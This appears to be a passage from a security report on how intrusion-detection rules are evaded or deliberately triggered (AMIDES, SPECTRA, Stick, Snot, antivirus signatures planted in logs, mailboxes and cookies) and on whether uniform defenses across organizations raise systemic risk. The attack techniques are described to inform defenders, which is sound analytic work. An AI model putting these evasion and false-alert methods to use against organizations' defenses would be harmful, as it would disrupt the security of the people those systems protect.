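The researchers could have adjusted the threshold to raise the detection rate to 75%, but only about one alert in ten would then have been real. On their data, this would have caught 26 more evasions but produced roughly 3,500 false alerts in two weeks.

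The absence of false alerts is less surprising because the monitored computers ran few kinds of programs. They ran a remote-controlled web browser and related programs, such as PDF viewers, for the agency's staff, and only 266 different program names appeared in all 155 million records. Computers used by programmers or system administrators run a much wider range of commands, some of which resemble attacks, so AMIDES might raise more false alerts on them.

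AMIDES also depends on clean training data. If the logs it trains on already contain evasions, it learns to treat them as harmless. The researchers simulated this by moving between 10% and 30% of their evasions into the training data. AMIDES then detected clearly fewer of the remaining evasions, though it still caught many without false alerts. The researchers recommend checking the logs before the first training.

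An attacker could also try to evade AMIDES, for instance by padding a malicious command with words that are common in harmless ones. The researchers thought this would be difficult because the attacker gets only one chance before an alert appears, and they left it for later study. The attacker would lack the organization's logs, so the attacker's copy of AMIDES might behave differently from the organization's.

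The SPECTRA results suggest that an attacker doesn't need to target AMIDES to evade it. Shoaib, Muthusamy and colleagues tested SPECTRA's evasions on the leading evasion detector, set so that it raised no false alerts. It caught 22.7% of them, compared with 69.9% of the evasions from the earlier study. The detector was presumably AMIDES, since 358 out of 512 is 69.9%. A method that compares words would probably do badly here, because a command that uses a different tool may share few words with the rule.

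### How far the evasion results apply

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues studied one type of rule in detail. They also looked through the rest of the collection and wrote three evasions for each of three other types, which cover web requests, changes to Windows settings, and scripts in PowerShell, a Windows tool for automating tasks. AMIDES caught all nine evasions without a false alert, but the harmless records in those tests were artificial, and the researchers said the numbers were too small to be statistically significant. They don't know what share of those other rules an attacker could evade.

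The 292 rules in the evasion study are also old, and SigmaHQ may have improved many of them since 2021. The Sigma collection had grown to about 3,000 rules by 2024, according to Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues, and *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) used 3,635 validated open-source Sigma rules to train a language model. The evasion study's sample is equal to about 8% of that last number. However, SPECTRA's 2026 results concern the same type of rule, so the problem has probably not gone away.

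Finally, the same researchers designed AMIDES and wrote the evasions used to test it. All 512 test cases were reworded commands, the kind of change AMIDES handles best. Its 70% detection rate is therefore better evidence of how well it detects rewording than of how well it would detect everything a real attacker might do. The researchers point out that AMIDES can't detect very different methods, such as inserting malicious code into a harmless program that is already running.

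### Setting off alerts on purpose

An attacker attempting over-stimulation tries to satisfy all of a rule's conditions, rather than looking for one to break, as in evasion. Over-stimulation is often easier than evasion because the activity doesn't have to accomplish anything. To match the photo-gallery rule, an attacker only has to send a request whose address contains "export-all," even if the server has no such page.

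Around 2001, several people wrote programs that used Snort's published rules to trigger false alerts automatically. Each program reads a rule, builds a message that meets all its conditions, and fills in the rest at random. The message triggers an alert but exploits nothing. *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator* (Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer, 2003) lists three reasons an attacker might want to cause many false alerts: to overload the computer that runs the detection system, to make the staff stop paying attention, and to hide a real attack among the false ones.

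One of these programs, Stick, could produce 450 alerts in two seconds, each from a random address. An analyst who spent one minute on each alert would need seven and a half hours to review them all. *Fun with Packets*, by Stick's author, Giovanni, describes the program as an attack on the human processes that support intrusion detection. Stick could also stop the detection software itself. *Re: Stick DOS*, which Giovanni posted to a mailing list as Cortez (2001), reports that RealSecure 5.5 shut itself down with an error during testing. Stick used Snort's rules, so an attacker could use one product's public rules to disable another product that was closed.

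Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, were more worried about quieter uses. They called the technique "squealing," after Snort's pig logo, and wrote a tool that could generate messages matching nearly all of Snort's rules at the time. An attacker with such a tool could fake the messages' source address to make an innocent organization appear to be attacking. A suspect could argue that the alerts were worthless as evidence, since anyone could have produced them. An attacker could also set off the same alert harmlessly for weeks until the analysts learned to ignore it, then carry out the real attack. If a system learns what is normal from past activity, an attacker could feed it misleading examples. AMIDES has this weakness too if nobody checks its training data.

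*Sneeze v 1.0 released* (Bailey, 2001) announced a false-alert generator for Snort that Bailey and a colleague had written on a single Friday. But traffic generated from a rule doesn't always trigger it. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer tested another tool, Snot, against a version of Snort slightly newer than the one Snot was written for, and it triggered the correct alert for 528 of 1,212 rules, or 44%. They also combined over-stimulation with evasion. At the time, Snort reported only the first rule that a message matched, so they were able to make a serious attack appear in its alerts as a minor one.

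Defenders soon had a partial answer. Before two computers send each other data such as web requests, they set up a connection through a short exchange of messages. Most of these tools sent isolated messages without this exchange, so Patton and colleagues recommended that detection systems check for it. Snort's developers later added conditions that did so. *Re: Generating packets from Snort 3 rules* (Tatistcheff, 2022) says the conditions were added to stop tools like Stick and Snot. An attacker can still set up a real connection and send matching text over it, but this takes more work and makes the source address much harder to fake. The check doesn't help with traffic that doesn't use connections.

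The openness of Snort's code affected which fixes were worth making. The maker of a closed product could have it recognize messages from Stick by their quirks and ignore them, because attackers couldn't easily find out which quirks it checked. In *Re: Patch for stick*, Snort's creator, Roesch (2001), wrote that Snort didn't have that luxury, since attackers could read its countermeasures and get around any weak ones. Snort's fix had to work even against people who knew about it.

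### Antivirus signatures in harmless files

Antivirus programs compare files with signatures, and many can automatically delete or quarantine a matching file. An attacker who can make a harmless file match a signature can therefore get it removed. *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues, 2017) tested this with four commercial products and the open-source ClamAV.

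The researchers first had to work out the signatures, because the commercial companies kept them secret. They used black-box probing on 9,969 malicious files that all five products detected, changing parts of each file and noting which changes made the alert disappear. Those parts had to belong to the signature. To check the method, they compared the signatures they had inferred for ClamAV with its published ones, and about half matched almost perfectly.

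On average, 38% of the signatures were patterns of bytes, the numbers that make up a file. Another 54% were fingerprints calculated from a whole file or a large section of it, and the method could not recover the remaining 8%. An attacker may be able to copy a short pattern almost anywhere, but a fingerprint is of little use in another file. Some of the patterns had little to do with what made the malware harmful. One contained the Windows product key of a well-known system for testing malware. The malware checked for this key to find out whether it was running on that system.

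The researchers then copied the patterns into harmless programs unrelated to the malware. On average, 68% of the patterns caused the product to report the program as malicious. The rate was 95% for ClamAV and between 23% and 94% for the commercial products. Products with low rates apparently checked where the pattern appeared in the file and what surrounded it, while the others mostly accepted it anywhere.

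An attacker who could already edit files on someone's computer would have more direct ways to do damage. But many programs write text from strangers into files, and that is enough. The researchers demonstrated three cases, each with a different antivirus product:

- A server records the usernames that people type when they try to log in. If one of them contains a signature, the antivirus program removes the log, along with the evidence that someone has been guessing passwords.
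- An email program keeps all messages in one file. A single email that contains a signature can lead the antivirus program to delete or quarantine the whole inbox.
- A web browser stores cookies, the small records that keep people logged in to websites, in one database. If a website sets a cookie whose name contains a signature, the antivirus program blocks the database, and the user has to log in again, which gives an attacker a chance to interfere.

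All three cases depend on a program that keeps a stranger's text in the same file as something valuable. The researchers suggest storing such data in separate files or encrypting it. They also recommend that antivirus companies tie each signature to a type of file and to the surrounding code.

Using several vendors made this attack easier in one respect, because only 5.2% of the signatures fully overlapped with one from another vendor. If a company's mail server runs one antivirus product and its employees' computers run another, the server may let through an email that the product on the computers then reacts to. The researchers point out that using the same signatures in both places would stop the email at the server. But the small overlap also limits the damage across companies, because a pattern that works against one vendor's customers usually won't affect another's.

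In 2014, text that matched the signature of an old virus called Stoned appeared in the Bitcoin blockchain, the shared record of transactions that many Bitcoin users keep on their own computers. Microsoft Security Essentials, a free antivirus program, flagged the blockchain file as malware and removed it. According to Wressnegger and colleagues, it's unclear who was responsible or whether the incident was an experiment or part of an attack. It shows how far over-stimulation can spread, because one addition to a shared file could affect everyone who had both the file and the antivirus program.

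The study is nine years old and covers only simple signatures. The researchers left out methods based on a program's behavior, which would be harder to imitate with a piece of text. The percentages may be quite different for today's products.

### From a wasted alert to an outage

If a defense only raises alerts, over-stimulation wastes analysts' time. This can be serious, especially during a real attack, but the analysts can switch off the rule once they notice what is happening, and customers may never know. If the defense responds automatically, the harm depends on what it blocks or deletes, and it happens before anyone has looked at the alert.

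Suppose the company with the photo gallery has set its firewall to block, for a day, any address that triggers the "export-all" rule. An attacker could post a link to the company's website with "export-all" added to the address and present it as a discount offer. Every customer who clicked on it would be locked out, and the attacker wouldn't have to break into anything or fake a source address. For traffic that doesn't need a connection, an attacker could also fake an important supplier's address and get the supplier blocked.

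The supplier's rule against an outdated file-sharing protocol accidentally disrupted many organizations at once. An attacker who knew a widely shared rule could try to cause similar disruption on purpose.

Organizations could avoid this by having a person approve every response, but real attacks are often too fast for that. In the PHP emergency of October 2026, a team that reviewed each match by hand would have fallen behind almost immediately. Whether to require approval also depends on the action, since blocking one request does much less harm than blocking its sender for a day or deleting the file that contains it. In the gallery example, blocking only the request would have caused each customer a single failed click.

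### Automating the search for evasions

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues searched for evasions by hand, but AI can probably shorten the search. SPECTRA's automated search found evasions for 72.9% of the Windows Sigma rules it targeted, compared with 37.6% for the earlier method. It also outperformed five general-purpose language models, though developers have released stronger models since.

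## Whether uniform defenses are more dangerous than varied ones

If organizations used different detection rules, one evasion would be much less likely to work against all of them. Attackers wouldn't necessarily get into fewer organizations overall, though, and an attacker who needed only one victim might find one more easily. Most arguments about uniformity are about operating systems. A famous one dates from 2003, when almost all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows and kept getting infected by worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another.

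### The case against a monoculture

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society as a whole. Their argument has six steps:

1. Electricity, food distribution, banking and emergency services all depend on networked computers.
2. An attack on computers threatens a whole society in only two cases. Either the target is unique and indispensable, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or the attack spreads uncontrollably from one machine to the next, which is a cascade failure.
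3. A society can find its few unique targets and concentrate on protecting them. It can't do this for everyone's home and office computers, whose users mostly aren't security experts.
4. Attacks cascade easily when computers are alike, because a worm doesn't have to guess much about its next target.
5. Having more computers doesn't help. A backup protects against random faults, but if it has the same weakness as the original, an attack that can reach both will disable both. Only different kinds of systems limit the damage.
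6. The market won't supply this variety, because Microsoft makes it hard for customers to leave. Governments therefore have to step in.

The report proposed that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government. At the time, Windows accounted for 94% of the comparable software sold to American consumers.

Geer and colleagues argued that fixing the flaws in Microsoft's software isn't enough, since many users don't install fixes, either because they don't know how or because they run systems too important to risk a faulty update. A fix had been available for six months when the Slammer worm struck. Another worm, Nimda, could use any of five flaws, so fixing one or two of them didn't stop it.

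The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases, published the report but said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at a security company that had Microsoft as a major customer, according to a 2014 Slashdot post by chicksdaddy in *OpenSSL*.

The fourth and fifth steps also apply to detection rules. An attacker who knows which rules a target uses has less to guess, and a second sensor with the same rules will miss the same attack. The second step fits less well because an evasion doesn't spread by itself. The attacker still needs an attack that works and a way to reach each victim. A worm that also evaded a widely shared rule would be a full cascade failure, since most of its victims would get no alert.

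### What variety costs

Geer restated the argument later that year in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), where Dave Aucsmith replied. Aucsmith's main point was that organizations standardize their computers to save money on buying, running and maintaining them. Many also write their own programs, which they would have to rewrite for each additional system. Aucsmith saw security as one cost among several, and thought specialists easily forget that organizations have computers to get work done.

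Aucsmith compared this to an airline, which doesn't buy as many types of aircraft as possible just to keep one design defect from grounding its whole fleet. The comparison describes airlines accurately, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. An airline with one type of aircraft accepts the risk that a single defect could stop all its flights in exchange for lower daily costs.

Geer thought that uniformity also had hidden costs. A farmer who grows a single crop needs more and more fertilizer and pesticide, and Geer believed that uniform computer systems similarly need more and more labor from system administrators. Neither writer gave figures, so we can't tell from their exchange which costs are larger.

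Bradner (2004) accepted that monocultures are dangerous but doubted that anyone could do much about them. If an organization bought operating systems from ten companies that shared no code, a flaw in one would put only about 10% of its computers at risk. But finding more than three suitable systems would be next to impossible, so Bradner called the talk about monocultures "accurate but irrelevant."

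Businesses seem to have agreed with Aucsmith and Bradner. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, a follow-up to the 2003 report, found that they expected diversification to cost more than it was worth. Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, told the magazine that the risk had grown since 2003.

### Schneier's revision

By 2010, Schneier had partly changed his mind. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he still considered monocultures dangerous but found three flaws in the earlier analysis.

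Schneier thought the argument that uniform systems are dangerous had exaggerated how alike computers were. The standard comparison is with the Irish potato famine, in which a disease destroyed genetically identical plants. The Storm worm, however, infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion that it could in theory have infected, or at most about 1%. Schneier attributed this to differences in antivirus programs, firewalls, intrusion detection systems, settings and fixes, even between computers with the same operating system.

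It had also played down the drawbacks of variety. Running two systems requires more expertise than running one, though not twice as much. Schneier argued that one system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by people who know each one less well.

Finally, the available variety was too small to help much. South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of kinds of potato, while a company might manage two operating systems or routers from three makers. Schneier thought two systems were little better than one, and that a mixed network could even be less secure because an attacker can choose its weakest system.

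Schneier concluded that protecting existing systems mattered more than diversifying them. Some uniformity is unavoidable, since computers have to follow the same standards to communicate.

Schneier's first point depends on organizations having different defenses. Aucsmith had made the same assumption seven years earlier, writing that computer systems vary in their antivirus software and firewalls and are standardized in how they connect to each other. Both were responding to a worry about operating systems, and the assumption may have been reasonable there. But it can't resolve a worry about shared defenses, because it presumes that defenses vary. If most organizations ran the same detection rules, the differences that Schneier credited with stopping Storm would be smaller.

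Schneier also credited how quickly defenders distribute new fixes and antivirus signatures. Sharing makes this speed possible, since one company can write a signature once and send it to all its customers. The Storm case therefore gives some support to both varied and shared defenses, but Schneier didn't estimate how much each contributed.

### Configuration, technology and trust attacks

In 2007, the US Air Force was planning to run nearly the same operating system and programs on all its new desktop computers. It asked for a workshop on the security risks, and Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, two computer scientists at Cornell University, wrote up the findings. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Birman and Schneider, 2008) divides attacks into three classes by the kind of weakness they use.

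| Class | What the attacker exploits | Who introduced the weakness | Effect of a monoculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | The way someone set up the system | An administrator or user | Fewer weaknesses, because experts can check one standard setup |
| Technology attack | An error in the software's code or design | The software's maker | More damage, because every copy has the same error |
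| Trust attack | A wrong assumption about which machines are safe to trust | The designer of the system or network | Fewer ways in, because there are fewer kinds of machine to attack |

Suppose the company with the photo gallery never changed the program's default administrator password. Someone who logs in with it is carrying out a configuration attack. Requesting the "export-all" page is a technology attack, because the gallery's maker wrote the flaw into every copy. It is a trust attack if the intruder then uses the gallery server to read payroll files from another server that answers any request from inside the company.

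Variety can do harm in the trust class. Machines inside an organization often trust each other more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who takes over any one of them can more easily reach the rest. If the organization runs five kinds of server, the attacker can look for a flaw in any of them.

Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture, then add artificial diversity, meaning automatic random variation between copies of the same software. They reasoned that attackers use the easiest method that works, which the workshop's experts believed was usually exploiting a configuration error. One carefully checked setup would remove most of those errors. Attackers would then turn to flaws in the software itself, where a monoculture is weakest, and artificial diversity would protect against some of these attacks.

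Windows Vista already had one form of artificial diversity. It placed parts of the operating system at random locations in each computer's memory, so an attack that relied on a particular location would usually fail on other machines. The computers would still look the same to administrators and involve the same training and maintenance, which avoids most of the costs that Aucsmith and Schneier described. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination of uniformity and artificial diversity "a very sensible defense."

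The advice has weak points, most of which the workshop report covers. The experts had no data on how common configuration attacks were, and suggested that the National Security Agency could check. Artificial diversity does not always work, and it often turns a break-in into a crash, which is a poor result for a system that has to keep running. Trust attacks need a separate remedy, such as giving each machine access only to what it needs.

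### Where the evasion of a shared rule fits

Evading a shared rule most resembles a technology attack. The rule's author left a gap between the attack space and the signature space, and everyone who uses the rule has the same gap. Checking the settings more carefully wouldn't find it, because no administrator made a mistake.

Some missed attacks do fall into the configuration class. An organization may never have turned on the right rule, or may not collect the logs that the rule searches. A standard set of rules chosen by experts would help, just as a standard desktop would have helped the Air Force. A small team that wrote all its own rules to be different would probably have more of these gaps.

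The diversity that Birman and Schneider recommended is harder to apply to detection rules. Every copy of Suricata could arrange its memory differently and still look for the text "export-all," so an attacker who avoided that text would evade them all. Similarly, according to the workshop report, random changes to a program's inner workings can't stop an attack that exploits a mistake in an interface's intended design. To protect a shared rule through diversity, defenders would have to vary what the rule looks for, which is harder than rearranging memory.

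The case for uniform desktops only partly supports uniform rules. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in 2024, Layton used Birman and Schneider's work to defend the concentrated market for security products. But Birman and Schneider recommended combining uniformity with automatic variation, and buying the same product doesn't by itself give customers that variation.

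### An example with 100 organizations

Suppose 100 organizations all use one security product, and attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding a way to evade it. If they succeed, they get into all 100; otherwise, they get into none. On average, they breach 0.1 × 100 = 10 organizations a month, but they breach all 100 in the same month about once every ten months.

Now suppose five products are each used by 20 organizations and each have the same 10% risk. If the products are independent, attackers who evade one are no more likely to evade another.

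- The average loss is 5 × 0.1 × 20 = 10 organizations, exactly as before.
- The chance that all 100 fall is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. At that rate it would happen about once in 8,300 years.
- The chance that at least one group of 20 falls is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Variety therefore makes a total collapse 10,000 times less likely, but makes a smaller loss about four times more likely than any loss was before. The average loss doesn't change. Layton quotes the same point from the workshop report, that diversity "multiplies the number of distinct attacks that can compromise some platform someplace."

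Whether this is a good trade depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who will accept any victim succeeds in 41% of months instead of 10%. A spy targeting one organization has a 10% chance either way. Only an attacker who wants to hit everyone at once is clearly worse off.

The answer also depends on how the harm grows with the number of victims. If the 100 organizations are hospitals and 20 of them lose their computers, ambulances can go to the other 80. If all 100 lose them, the ambulances have nowhere to go, and the harm may be far more than five times as great. Geer and colleagues worried about this kind of loss in 2003, and many people would accept more frequent small losses to avoid it.

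In the same example, if two independent products are each used by half of the organizations, the chance that all 100 fall is 1%, and the chance that at least half fall is 19%. Geer and colleagues wrote that a limit of 50% would make the risk of monoculture moot, which seems too optimistic. Schneier's view that two systems are little better than one seems too pessimistic, since a tenfold drop in the chance of total collapse is worth having. There is no agreed point at which uniformity becomes dangerous. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* finds that people mostly rely on recognizing a monoculture when they see one, and asks the US standards agency, NIST, to define it.

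### Common-cause failure

The figure of 1 in 100,000 assumes that the five products have nothing in common. Suppose instead that all five makers copied the same detection rule from a public collection, and that half of each product's 10% risk comes from that rule. In 5% of months, attackers would then get around the rule and evade all five products at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several defenses fail together because they share a weakness.

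The NRC, which regulates nuclear power plants in the United States, describes a simple way to calculate this, called the beta factor model. It divides the total risk Q of each component into an independent part and a common part:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the share of the risk that comes from the common cause. In the example, Q is 10% and β is one half, so βQ is 5%. The chance that all five products fail independently in the same month adds almost nothing to this. In the table, each product's total risk is still 10%.

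| | One product | Five independent products | Five products with a shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of organizations lost in a month | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one group falls | 10% | 41% | 27% |
| Chance that all 100 fall | 10% | 0.001% | 5% |

The organizations pay to maintain five products, but this only halves the chance that they all fall together. Sharing less helps, but even if the common rule accounts for just 1% of each product's risk, the chance that all 100 fall is still about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times lower than with one product and 100 times higher than with five that share nothing.

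However many products there are, the chance that they all fail together can't drop below βQ, so variety can reduce it by a factor of 1/β at most. If half of the risk is shared, even 50 products would only halve that chance compared with using one. Once there are a few products, finding and removing the weaknesses they share does more good than adding another.

Shared parts can be hard to see from outside. The NRC warns that "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design." In 1998, similar packing material failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. Different security products can also share parts. Snort is the engine in Cisco's firewalls, and several products include Suricata. The Slashdot post on OpenSSL, a free encryption program built into many companies' products, called it the new face of monoculture.

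The pump failure was also rare. The NRC found no case of this type that affected different kinds of pump between 2006 and 2020, so the variety may have worked well most of the time. But a shared part in a pump fails when it happens to wear out, whereas an attacker can look for the part that several security products share and target it. The historical rate of common-cause failures in machinery may therefore understate the risk in computer security.

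The beta factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause makes every component fail. The NRC normally uses a more detailed model that allows for partial failures, such as two out of three. If only three of the five products contained the copied rule, evading it would expose 60 organizations, and the other 40 would be safe unless attackers also evaded their products.

Two studies suggest that different products don't share all their weaknesses, although neither measured β. The attack that evaded Snort in tests by Mutz and colleagues set off three RealSecure rules, and Wressnegger and colleagues found that few antivirus signatures fully overlapped between vendors.

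### How popularity changes the risk

The example keeps each product's risk at 10% no matter how many organizations use it. In reality, popularity probably changes the risk, and could either raise or lower it.

Attackers have more reason to study a popular product than a rare one. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) cites a mathematical model of why malware authors ignored Apple's computers for so long. If Macs were as easy to attack as their competitors, a rational malware author would still ignore them until they had about a sixth of the market. The same logic might protect an organization with unusual detection rules, as long as nobody had a reason to attack it in particular. A tool that finds evasions automatically would weaken this protection, because studying a rare product would no longer take much effort.

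A popular product can also be a better one. A large antivirus company protects more computers, so it may see new malware first, and it has more staff to write signatures. Geer, Jardine and Leverett accept that these advantages are real, even though they argue that concentration is dangerous overall.

They illustrate the choice with a small firm that stops 75% of attacks and a large provider that stops 99.9%. The provider attracts far more attacks, and one success there exposes its customers. If the firm would face one attack on its own, it is safer with the provider only if the provider faces no more than 287 attacks, because the chance of stopping all 287 is 0.999²⁸⁷, or about 75%. If the firm would face two, the limit rises to about 575.

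This calculation assumes that attacks are independent and equally likely to succeed. That is unrealistic when attackers keep trying variations of one method against one defense. The provider may learn from a failed attempt and stop the next ten, or the attackers may learn from it and succeed. The numbers are hypothetical, so they don't show whether small firms should use large providers.

Quality can matter more than variety, however. Suppose the 100 organizations spent the money for four extra products on improving one, and cut its monthly risk from 10% to 5%. The average loss would fall to five organizations a month, with a 5% chance of losing all 100. That is the same chance of total collapse as with five products that share a rule, but half the average loss. If the organizations instead spread the money over five independent products, and this raised each one's risk to 12%, the average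 loss would be 12 organizations, but total collapse would remain extremely unlikely.

### Using several products inside one organization

Each organization in the example so far has had one product, but an organization can also place two products one after the other, so that an attacker has to evade both. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes this option. It notes that makers of malware detection products update them at different times and have different priorities, so using different products in different places makes it more likely that at least one will catch a given attack.

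If an organization runs two products, each with an independent 10% chance of being evaded, the chance of an attacker evading both is 1%. This lowers the organization's average loss as well as the chance of a disaster, while dividing 100 organizations among five products lowers only the chance of a disaster. A common cause removes much of this benefit too. If half of each product's risk comes from a shared rule, the chance of evading both rises to a little over 5%.

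How the products are arranged matters as much as how many there are. If a company protects half of its computers with one product and half with the other, and an intruder on any computer can reach all the rest, the attacker needs to evade only one product. The chance of evading at least one is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, almost double the 10% risk with a single product. Schneier makes this point about the weakest system in a mixed network, and variety makes trust attacks easier in the same way.

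Running two products in series also gives an attacker two sets of rules to trigger on purpose. If both products respond automatically, the attacker can cause an outage by matching a rule in either one, as Wressnegger and colleagues warned for email. An organization that adds a second product to catch more attacks could reduce this danger by having that product raise alerts without deleting or blocking anything.

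## How alike organizations' defenses are in practice

Businesses buy endpoint protection from a fairly small number of companies, but they differ much more in which network rules they run and which attackers they know about. Someone who learns one organization's defenses therefore learns part of what protects many others, but probably not all of any other organization's defenses. The evidence is uneven because market researchers regularly measure who sells the products, while only a few studies have looked at what security teams do with them.

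### Who sells endpoint protection

The research company Gartner estimates that CrowdStrike and Microsoft together hold about 40% of the $18 billion endpoint protection market (IT Channel Oxygen, *Gartner names 6 ‘leaders’ in $18bn endpoint protection market. Who are they?*, 2026). Their combined share has grown quickly. IDC, another research company, put it at 34.1% for the year to June 2022, up from 26.9% the year before. Microsoft cites later IDC figures that put its own share at 25.8% in 2023 and 28.6% in 2024. Gartner and IDC may define the market differently, so the exact increase since 2022 is uncertain.

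The rest of the market is more spread out. IDC (2023) found that the six largest sellers held 55.2% of the corporate market in 2022, which left almost half to smaller firms. IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) still calls the market fragmented and finds that shares vary with the size of the customer. An attacker targeting large banks would therefore meet a different mix of products from one targeting dentists.

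These figures allow a rough test of the claim that learning one defense reveals them all. Suppose each company's share of revenue equals its share of organizations, and pick two organizations at random. The chance that both use the same company's product is the sum of the squared market shares. If CrowdStrike and Microsoft have 20% each, they contribute 0.2² + 0.2² = 8%. The other sellers can add at most 12 percentage points, as long as none is bigger than those two. The chance is then between 8% and 20%, so an attacker who had learned to evade one organization's product would usually find a different one at the next. But even at 8%, about 80,000 of a million organizations would use the same product as the first, so learning one defense could plausibly reveal thousands of others, though not all of them.

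Revenue is an imperfect guide to how many organizations a product protects, because a bank with 100,000 computers brings in far more than a dentist with five. Windows also comes with a basic Microsoft antivirus program at no extra charge, so Microsoft's share of protected computers is probably larger than its share of sales.

Organizations' defenses may also become more alike. According to IT Channel Oxygen, Gartner finds that security chiefs want to buy from fewer companies, and it counted 400 reported mergers among security companies in 2025.

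### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, about 1% of the world's total. Layton cites an insurer's estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. Airlines, hospitals and banks were among the worst hit, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 5,000 flights. CrowdStrike reported 12 days later that 99% of the affected systems were working again.

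The figure is only one percent, despite CrowdStrike's large market share, because the company sells mainly to businesses and most home computers don't run its software. The losses were large because of where the affected computers were. An attacker could likewise do great harm with an evasion that works on very few of the world's computers, if those computers run hospitals and airports.

The outage shows how widely a supplier's mistake can spread when many customers accept the same update, even if none of them makes an error. The network rule that "broke everything" at one security firm's clients spread in a similar way, though on a much smaller scale.

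The CrowdStrike outage is weak evidence of how many organizations a single evasion would work against. CrowdStrike already had a trusted connection to every computer that crashed, which an attacker would lack. Different settings or a second defense might also stop an attack at some organizations that use the product. But everyone noticed the crashes immediately, while an evasion could go unnoticed for months. The outage is a better guide to what could happen if an attacker took over a supplier's update system, or found a way to make one shared rule block something essential at every customer.

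Releasing updates in stages also does less against evasion than against faulty updates. Jason Arbon, who runs a software-testing company, told Layton that CrowdStrike should have sent the update to a small group of machines first and stopped if they no longer responded. That would catch an update that crashes computers but not a detection rule that misses some attacks, because a computer with such a rule keeps running normally.

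### Different suppliers, same clients

Network rules from different suppliers overlap very little. The security company studied in *Ruling the Rules* bought some of its rules from Emerging Threats and Talos and wrote others itself. Vermeer and colleagues found about 115,000 different sets of detection conditions, of which only 63 appeared in more than one supplier's rules.

The comparison counted only exact matches, so two rules that detect the same attack counted as different if they were worded differently. However, Vermeer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Asad and Gashi that also compared what the rules did. It tested four open and commercial rule collections on part of a university network, and rules from the two suppliers produced largely different alerts.

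Despite this variety between suppliers, the company's clients had the same rules by default. The company, which Vermeer and colleagues identify in a later summary as the Dutch firm Fox-IT, combined all the collections and switched on every rule, so a single sensor had more than 65,000. An attack that got past all of them at one client would probably get past them at another.

The company's own rules would have been the hardest for an outsider to learn. They made up about 3% of the rules on record but appeared in 27% of the incidents that analysts judged genuine. An attacker who had bought both suppliers' collections could have read almost every rule and still missed some of the most useful ones. The 27% figure may overstate the attacker's disadvantage, because a purchased rule may also have triggered in some of those incidents.

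Counting shared rules can also be misleading because most rules have little effect. Only about 5% of this company's rules contributed to any incident that its analysts investigated. Two organizations could share nearly all their rules except the few that catch intruders, or they could have only those few in common.

### How security teams change their rules

Many security teams adjust their rules to the network they protect. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer and colleagues interviewed people at nine organizations between June 2020 and March 2022. Eight of the organizations had rules of their own, and the ninth planned to write some. At least three used no outside rules at all. The organizations that monitored clients' networks typically spent several weeks learning a new client's network and adjusting its sensors.

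Seven of the nine teams aimed to cover the threats to a particular network rather than every known threat. Five of those seven removed old rules that a client no longer needed, for example because the client had replaced the software they protected. Other teams kept such rules if the threat was serious enough. Teams also switched off rules that raised too many false alarms. One analyst described doing this to a rule that "goes haywire, doesn't let us sleep at night." At another organization, staff could change a badly performing rule so that it only raised an alert instead of blocking traffic.

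All this makes organizations less alike, but not all of it makes them harder to attack. If a team switches off half of a published collection of rules, an attacker who has prepared to evade the whole collection can still get in, and has at most done some unnecessary work. Only rules that the team adds can catch an attack designed to evade the published ones.

Switching off a rule, however, protects against over-stimulation because attackers can no longer trigger it, while adding a rule does not.

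Rules that a team writes itself may also be less distinctive than they seem. The organizations in *Alert Alchemy* drew on public blogs and vulnerability reports for their rules, and some exchanged information with others in their industry. Two teams that read the same description of an attack might miss the same variation of it.

The interviews also probably overstate how much the average organization's defenses differ from others'. Everyone interviewed wrote or managed rules as part of their job, and seven of the 17 worked for the same company. A small business that installs a security product and never changes its settings probably has defenses much more similar to those of the product's other customers. None of these studies measured how many such businesses exist.

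### Rules written from the same evidence

The workshop experiment by Teuwen and colleagues gives some idea of how much rules differ when people write them separately. All 60 participants had the same recordings of each attack and similar instructions, yet their rules varied widely in quality. For an attack in which a web server reveals its own settings, recall averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Rules within one standard deviation of that average would catch from about a quarter to about three-quarters of the attack samples.

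The researchers compare two rules for this attack. The first checks the request for the settings page's usual name, so it misses requests that encode the name. It also raises an alert when the server refuses to show the page. The second checks the server's reply for the page's title, so it detects the leak however the attacker worded the request. An attacker who knew only the first rule could evade it and still set off the second.

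However, a wide range of scores doesn't show that rules have different gaps. Two rules that each catch half the samples may miss the same half, in which case having two authors made no difference. Some overlap is likely because some samples were harder to detect than others.

### Lists of known attackers

Security companies also sell threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and how they work. Much of it consists of indicators, such as network addresses, domain names and fingerprints of files that attackers have used. Many network rules just look for one of these indicators. Vermeer and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 updates to Emerging Threats' paid rules and found that all 100 were based on threat intelligence.

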